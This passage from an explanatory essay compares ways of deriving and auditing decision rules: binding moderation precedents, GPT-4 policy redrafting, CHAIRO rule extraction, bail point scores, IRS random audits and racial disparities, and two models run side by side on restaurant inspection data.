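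Chen and Zhang compared this procedure with the usual one, in which people or a language model decide from written guidelines. They recruited 35 people from three subreddits to judge comments and 60 people from a survey platform to rate how toxic posts were. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the precedent procedure matched the group's recorded decisions.

| Group whose decisions were the target | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
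|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus subreddit | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Games subreddit | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| AmItheAsshole subreddit | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The gains depended on making the precedents binding. Participants also gave their own verdicts after reading the precedents, but in the four groups with significant gains, these were no better than verdicts based on the guidelines. AmItheAsshole was again the exception, and participants' own verdicts there beat the guideline-based ones by 20 points. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community is unusual because it tolerates doubtful posts.

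Binding precedents had an advantage in this test, because the correct answers came from the same records as the precedents. The main weakness of the design is that nobody can declare an old decision wrong. If moderators have always let regular members insult newcomers, binding precedents will protect the next regular who does it, even if the rule forbids it. In the courts, higher courts can overrule precedents. A platform would similarly need someone who can remove cases from the collection, and it would have to drop precedents whenever it amended the rule behind them. Chen and Zhang didn't test rules and precedents together, so their results don't show which should prevail.

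Similar wording is also a crude guide to which cases are alike. HYPO, a program Kevin Ashley described in a 1991 book, compared cases more exactly, using factors that favored one side or the other. People first coded these factors for each case, usually a trade secrets dispute. HYPO then cited a precedent for one side, answered it for the other, and replied for the first side. One way to answer a precedent is to distinguish it, or point out a difference that makes it a poor guide to the new case.

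Suppose a company sues a rival over a stolen design. An employee had signed a confidentiality agreement, which helps the company, but the company had shown the design to outsiders, which helps the rival. The company cites a case in which an employee had also signed an agreement and the owner of the secret won. The rival distinguishes that case by pointing out that its defendant had bribed the employee. The rival then cites a case that the defendant won, in which an employee had signed an agreement and the owner had disclosed the secret to outsiders. HYPO would rank the second case as more "on point" because it shares both factors with the new case, while the first shares only the agreement. In general, one precedent is more on point than another if it shares with the new case every factor that the other does, and at least one more.

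For the driver on the way to the hospital, the cases with the most similar wording would involve other cars going the same speed on the same road. A system like HYPO would distinguish the driver's case from all of them, provided that someone had recorded the emergency. But people have to choose the factors in advance and code every case. HYPO also produced only arguments, which a person still had to weigh to reach a decision.

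### Using expert decisions to redraft the rule

Decisions can also improve the wording of a rule and then play no further part. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a workflow like this. Experts write a policy and label a small set of examples. GPT-4 then labels the same examples from the policy, without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify it. They repeat this until they are satisfied. GPT-4's labels can then train a much smaller model that handles posts in bulk. OpenAI said the workflow cut policy development from months to hours.

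Suppose a policy bans selling illegal drugs, and an expert marks an offer of a spare asthma inhaler as a violation. GPT-4 allows the post because the policy mentions only illegal drugs. The experts can add prescription medicines to the text, and the next version will cover thousands of similar posts.

Not every disagreement calls for a new draft, though. GPT-4 may have misread a clear policy, or the expert may have made a mistake. If the expert followed an unwritten exception, someone has to decide whether to add it to the policy.

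Later work indirectly supports the workflow. Chakrabarti and colleagues used a similar cycle of labelling and redrafting to write the policies for CoPE, with good results. OpenAI later trained models specifically to apply written policies, including gpt-oss-safeguard in 2025. Volunteer moderators can use a version of the same cycle through the trial on older posts in Reddit's Rules Hub.

The typical failure is a policy that fits the examples but few other cases. Suppose the experts label 50 examples and redraft the policy until the model gets all 50 right. Even on 50 fresh examples, a system that is wrong 5.8 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. On a platform with a million posts a day, that error rate would mean 58,000 mistakes a day. The real rate could be higher, because the experts wrote the policy to fit those 50 examples. They need to test the final policy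 on a second set that they haven't looked at. They should also check that users can still understand the policy, since wording that works for a model may confuse people.

### Turning decisions into rules that people can approve

Drafters can also start from a log of past decisions and work out what rule would explain it. Mou and Wu (2026), in *CHAIRO*, have language models write the rules. They first train a model on labelled posts and similar past cases to produce comparable cases for any new post. A second model reads each post with its comparable cases and writes a rule that covers them. Mou and Wu then train the first model again, this time to state a rule, give a comparison, reason from both and decide.

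CHAIRO's average F1 score on a set of real moderation cases was 89.2 percent. A model trained on reasoning without explicit rules scored 83.9, and one trained on rules drawn from single posts scored 84.7. Three people with moderation experience compared 100 pairs of rules without knowing where they came from, and preferred CHAIRO's rules to those drawn from single posts in 85 percent of cases. When Mou and Wu gave CHAIRO's rules to a different model, that model's score rose from 74.3 to 88.7.

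That last gain may be partly an illusion. The paper's main example is a post claiming that discriminating against people with low exam scores doesn't count as discrimination. CHAIRO's "rule" for this post is that "this example" indirectly amounts to discrimination, which is a verdict on one post. If many of the rules are like this, giving them to another model also gives it the answers. Nobody could sensibly ratify them either, because there might be 10,000 rules for a log of 10,000 posts. The annotators only judged which of two rules was better, so they might not have approved of either.

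Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, show what a rule looks like when people can debate it. Their method is to select a few features, fit a regression that predicts the outcome, and round the weights. If β*ⱼ* is the fitted weight of feature *j*, its points are

10 × β*ⱼ* / max |β|, rounded to the nearest whole number.

The researchers applied this to about 165,000 nonviolent cases from a large American prosecutor's office, to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date:

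| Age | Points | Court dates missed before | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 8 | None | 0 |
| 21–25 | 6 | One | 6 |
| 26–30 | 4 | Two | 8 |
| 31–50 | 2 | Three | 9 |
| 51 or over | 0 | Four or more | 10 |

One possible rule is to release without bail everyone who scores below 10.5. A 24-year-old who has missed one court date scores 12 and needs bail, while a 40-year-old who has missed two court dates scores 10 and does not. Judges released 69 percent of these defendants without bail. Jung and colleagues estimate that the rule would release 84 percent and raise the share who miss court only from 13.3 to 13.6 percent. The rule's two features, age and missed court dates, predicted about as well as a complex model with 64 features. Because of selective labels, the estimates for defendants whom judges did not release depend on assumptions.

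The table makes it easy to see that, under the rule, being 22 instead of 52 counts as much as having already missed a court date. A legislature could discuss whether that is fair, but it could hardly do the same with a model of 64 features.

Jung and colleagues fitted their points to missed court dates, so the table does not describe judges' tacit norms. The same three steps would work with judges' decisions as the labels, but the resulting rule might be embarrassing. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judicial decisions, reports an experiment in which a two-factor rule was the best fit for 75.5 percent of participants' bail decisions. It also cites a 1975 study of judges who claimed to consider many factors but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. An agency that distilled those judges' decisions would get a rule to follow the prosecutor's recommendation.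 Few legislatures would adopt such a rule, which is a good reason to require ratification.

However, a committee may ratify a biased rule without noticing, because the rule looks neutral. Suppose officers ticket group B more often than group A, and drivers in group B tend to have older cars. A model with no data on group membership may still produce the rule "ticket older cars", which a busy committee might approve as a safety measure. The committee should therefore see how many people in each group the rule would affect, and some cases where it would change the result.

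A short rule will also omit facts that matter. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that individual decisions are especially valuable when highly relevant information, including morally relevant information, isn't readily available for training. The rule would need to let a judge depart from it in such cases and explain why.

### Asking a panel for new decisions

An agency that trusts neither its record of past decisions nor a literal reading of its rules can ask people for new judgments on a sample of cases. Balagopalan and colleagues favor this approach because they found that models trained on normative labels predict how people judge violations better than models trained on factual labels.

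The agency first draws cases from everything it might have to judge, including cases that officials ignored. It removes the old decision, along with names and other details that reveal a person's group but are irrelevant to the rule. Several panelists then judge each case separately, using the rule and a stated standard of proof. After recording their answers, they discuss the cases they disagreed on. The agency uses the results to train or test a model.

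Having several people judge each case removes much of the noise. If five panelists are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. But a panel doesn't correct mistakes that most of its members share. It also takes more work, since five people who spend three minutes on each of 2,000 cases need 500 hours in total, whereas using the log of past decisions takes almost no work.

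A trained panel makes sense when the question is what a technical text implies, such as whether a child qualifies for a tax credit. A representative panel makes more sense when the rule depends on ordinary standards, as a ban on "offensive" posts does. Who sits on the panel can decide the result. Suppose a slur targets 20 percent of a forum's members, all of whom think it breaks the rules, and 40 percent of the other members agree. A representative panel would find a violation by 52 percent to 48 (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52), while a panel with no targeted members would find no violation by 60 percent to 40. Because earlier research had found that experience with toxic posts strongly affects people's ratings, Chen and Zhang separated raters who had been targets of such posts from those who had only seen them.

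Their results also suggest that a new panel will not simply reproduce the logged decisions. In two of the three subreddits, community members who used the guidelines to judge comments matched the moderators' decisions less often than the binding precedents did. The members may have misunderstood the rules, or the moderators may have departed from them.

Panelists also judge from a file, without seeing the driver or being responsible for what happens next. They can miss what an experienced official would notice on the spot. The food inspectors in King County avoided this problem by judging the same kitchen together, but that took a day of their time every week. New labels also go out of date, so the agency has to reconvene the panel when it changes the rule.

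### Checking cases at random

A panel can relabel only recorded cases, and an enforcement agency mostly records the people it suspected. Some agencies correct for this by also checking people at random. The best-documented example is the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, whose examiners go through randomly selected tax returns almost line by line. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the IRS uses the results of these random checks, not the results of ordinary audits, to train one of its main models for selecting returns to audit.

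The checks don't have to be equally likely for everyone, as long as the agency knows the probabilities. If *pᵢ* is the probability of auditing return *i* and *yᵢ* is 1 when an audit finds an error, an unbiased estimate of the error rate among all *N* returns is

(1/*N*) × the sum of *yᵢ*/*pᵢ* over the audited returns.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 returns look risky. The agency audits half of these at random and finds 300 errors. It also audits 1 percent of the other 9,000 and finds 9 errors in 90 returns. In the raw log, 309 of 590 audited returns have errors, or 52 percent. Dividing each group's errors by its audit rate gives an estimate of 300/0.5 + 9/0.01 = 1,500 errors, or 15 percent of all returns. Most of these errors, 900, are on returns that look safe.

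Henderson and colleagues tested ways of combining this kind of sampling with the search for unpaid tax. Always auditing the returns with the highest predicted errors raised plenty of money but gave a badly biased picture of taxpayers as a whole. Choosing even a small share of returns at random greatly reduced the bias, but only sampling with known probabilities guaranteed an unbiased estimate.

Random audits can also show why an enforcement pattern exists. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighborhoods. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers.

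The researchers had the results of nearly 72,000 random audits. They knew the errors on every return filed by the credit claimants in this group, so they could simulate different ways of choosing whom to audit. Each simulation selected the same share of claimants as the IRS did, about 1.45 percent.

| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
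| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The disparity reverses when the target changes from overclaimed credits to all unpaid tax. People who overclaim credits have often listed a child who doesn't qualify, an error that was more common on Black claimants' returns. The largest underpayments usually come from unreported business income, and the people who fail to report it are disproportionately not Black. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the gap stems largely from a policy decision to pursue overclaimed credits. Prediction errors widened it, but a perfect predictor of overclaims would still have selected Black claimants almost twice as often as other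 claimants.

A log of ordinary audits could not have shown this, and its results can also be misleading. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the IRS counts an audit as having changed the tax bill even when the taxpayer simply didn't reply to its letters. IRS officials said that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. The agency uses past results to plan future audits, so it may keep selecting people who don't answer letters instead of people who owe tax.

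Random checks still depend on how many violations the examiners catch. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the IRS's random audits for 2014 to 2016 implied $145 billion a year in underreported individual taxes. After the IRS adjusted for errors that its examiners had probably missed, the figure was $278 billion. Missed violations can also bias comparisons between groups. If 20 percent of each group breaks a rule, but examiners catch 80 percent of violations in one group and 50 percent in the other, the random checks will show violation rates of 16 and 10 percent.

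Random checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong, and they are easy to cut when budgets shrink. The IRS's annual sample fell from about 45,000 returns in 2001 to about 4,000 in recent years. Recent samples include fewer than 500 claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit a year, down from more than 2,500, which makes differences between groups of claimants harder to measure.

The IRS introduced a new scoring model for these claimants in 2024 and planned trials of two machine learning models. In *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the agency had set no measurable goals for reducing the racial disparity. The IRS has since lost about 36 percent of its examination and collection staff, according to CFO Brew.

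### Running two models side by side

One of the planned IRS models would compete with the existing selection program, which relies on a large set of rules, and could replace it. An agency could instead permanently keep one model guided by the rules and another trained on logs of past decisions, run both on every case, and have people study the cases where the models' results differ.

Suppose a city licenses restaurants to put tables on the pavement. Last year its ten inspectors made 10,000 randomly assigned visits. A rule-guided model reads the permit rules and decides which visits found a violation. A log-trained model, fitted to the inspectors' decisions in earlier years, flags a visit when it estimates that the probability of a fine is above one half.

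| | Log-trained model flags | Log-trained model does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule-guided model flags** | 600 | 300 |
| **Rule-guided model does not flag** | 100 | 9,000 |

The models' results differ on 400 of the 1,000 visits that at least one model flags, although they match on 96 percent of all visits.

In the 300 visits that only the rule-guided model flags, the written rules prohibit something that inspectors usually allow. Their leniency may be a tacit exception worth keeping or lax enforcement. To find out, the city sorts these visits by type of violation, then checks what each inspector did last year and whether the owners belonged to group A or group B.

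| Violation | Visits among the 300 | What the inspectors did | Let go, group A | Let go, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables out up to ten minutes late | 150 | All ten let most go | 90% | 90% |
| Gas heater without a safety certificate | 60 | Six let all go, four fined all | 60% | 60% |
| Tables blocking the pavement | 90 | All ten let most of group A go | 90% | 10% |

The late tables look like an unspoken exception, because every inspector tolerates them and both groups benefit. The blocked pavements look like bias. The heaters look like lax enforcement by six inspectors, but the model trained on the logs doesn't distinguish those six from the rest, because it learns only that inspectors let 60 percent of heater violations go.

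To find the bias, the city has to compare the 300 disagreements with similar cases on which the models agree. All 90 blocked pavements among the disagreements belong to group A. Group B also blocked the pavement 90 times, but inspectors usually fined those owners. Both models flag those visits, so they are among the 600 on which the models agree. From the disagreements alone, the city could not tell whether group B keeps its pavements clear. Breaking the figures down by inspector would not have revealed the bias either, because all ten inspectors share it.

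The same goes for the 100 visits that only the log-trained model flags, where inspectors punish something the text allows. Suppose 60 involve loudspeakers pointed at nearby homes. If all ten inspectors fine these, whoever the owner is, the city has probably found a tacit prohibition. The other 40 led to fines for an "untidy frontage", and all the owners are in group B. If group A's frontages are just as untidy but inspectors don't fine them, the visits to group A are among the 9,000.

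These breakdowns can mislead when the numbers are small. Each inspector handled only about 15 of the late tables, so one who let 80 percent of them go and another who let 95 percent go might differ only by chance. A habit that all ten inspectors share and apply evenly can also be a bad one, since they might ignore late tables because they want to go home. The city should ask them to explain the practice and check whether neighbors complain about noise after closing time.

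Until it decides, the city should treat the two kinds of disagreement differently. Not fining late tables for another month does little harm, but fining someone for a loudspeaker that no rule prohibits would punish them under an unpublished law, which Fuller objected to. The city should therefore issue no fines in the 100 cases. If it adopts a rule against the conduct, any fines should apply only to later conduct.

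Reviewers need to check random samples of both the 600 visits that both models flagged and the 9,000 that neither flagged, because the models can agree and both be wrong. Both may rely on the same false entry in an inspector's notes, or miss a violation that inspectors don't look for or record. If reviewers recheck 100 of the 600 visits and find that 5 involved no violation, that suggests about 30 wrong flags. If they recheck 300 of the 9,000 and find 6 violations, that suggests about 180 missed violations, but with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 390. Even if they found none, there could still be as many as 90.

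With these checks, people review 800 visits, or 8 percent of the total. The reviewers should not know which model flagged a visit or whether it came from a random sample, so they judge each visit on its facts. For a similar reason, DWP mixes a control group into the advance requests that its staff review.

The design fails if the city treats the reviewers' decisions as a new log and retrains both models on them. The models will disagree less and less, which will look like progress even if they are only learning to share the reviewers' mistakes. To prevent this, the city can let the reviewers influence the rule-guided model only through published changes to the rules.

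### Who decides which norms to keep

Once the city knows that inspectors tolerate late tables but fine people for using loudspeakers, someone has to decide whether either practice should continue. No one can make that decision from the breakdown alone, and people disagree about who has the right to make it.

One answer is the legislators, here the city council. They wrote the rules, have to defend them in public, and can be voted out. Their claim to decide is strongest for the loudspeakers, because a new prohibition takes away a freedom that the written rules allow. But councils are slow, and an enforcement log may contain hundreds of small habits. Some leniency also works better unannounced. If the council publishes the ten-minute tolerance, restaurants may start treating ten past ten as closing time, and inspectors may feel they have to tolerate a quarter past. Supporters of written rules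 would reply that an unannounced tolerance benefits people who happen to know about it, while everyone else hurries to close on time.

Senior officials can set enforcement priorities faster than legislators can, and they know what their staff have time to do. They already set many of these priorities. Congress sets the conditions for tax credits, but Elzayn and colleagues note that it does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax. TIGTA reports that in 2022 the Treasury secretary directed the IRS not to use new funding to raise audit rates on households earning less than $400,000. But officials may prefer whatever is easiest to enforce. Auditing a credit claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The cheaper audits fell mostly on people with smaller underpayments and contributed to the racial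 gap in audit rates, though they may have looked like a sensible use of staff.

The remaining option is to ask the people who live under the rules. They know how a rule burdens them, and on Reddit they often helped create the norms that moderators enforce. An agency could consult them through a representative panel or a public comment period. For the late tables, though, these people include neighbors who want to sleep as well as restaurant owners, and the result may depend on who turns up. A majority can also be content with a norm that burdens a minority. If group A outnumbers group B, a vote might keep the inspectors' tolerance of group A's blocked pavements.

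The three answers can be combined by applying each to a different kind of norm. Senior officials could approve a small tolerance that applies to everyone, as long as they publish it and the council can reverse it. A new prohibition would need a council vote after a hearing for owners and neighbors. A practice that treats two groups differently for the same conduct would be left to the courts or to whatever law guarantees equal treatment, because neither officials nor a majority should be able to approve it.
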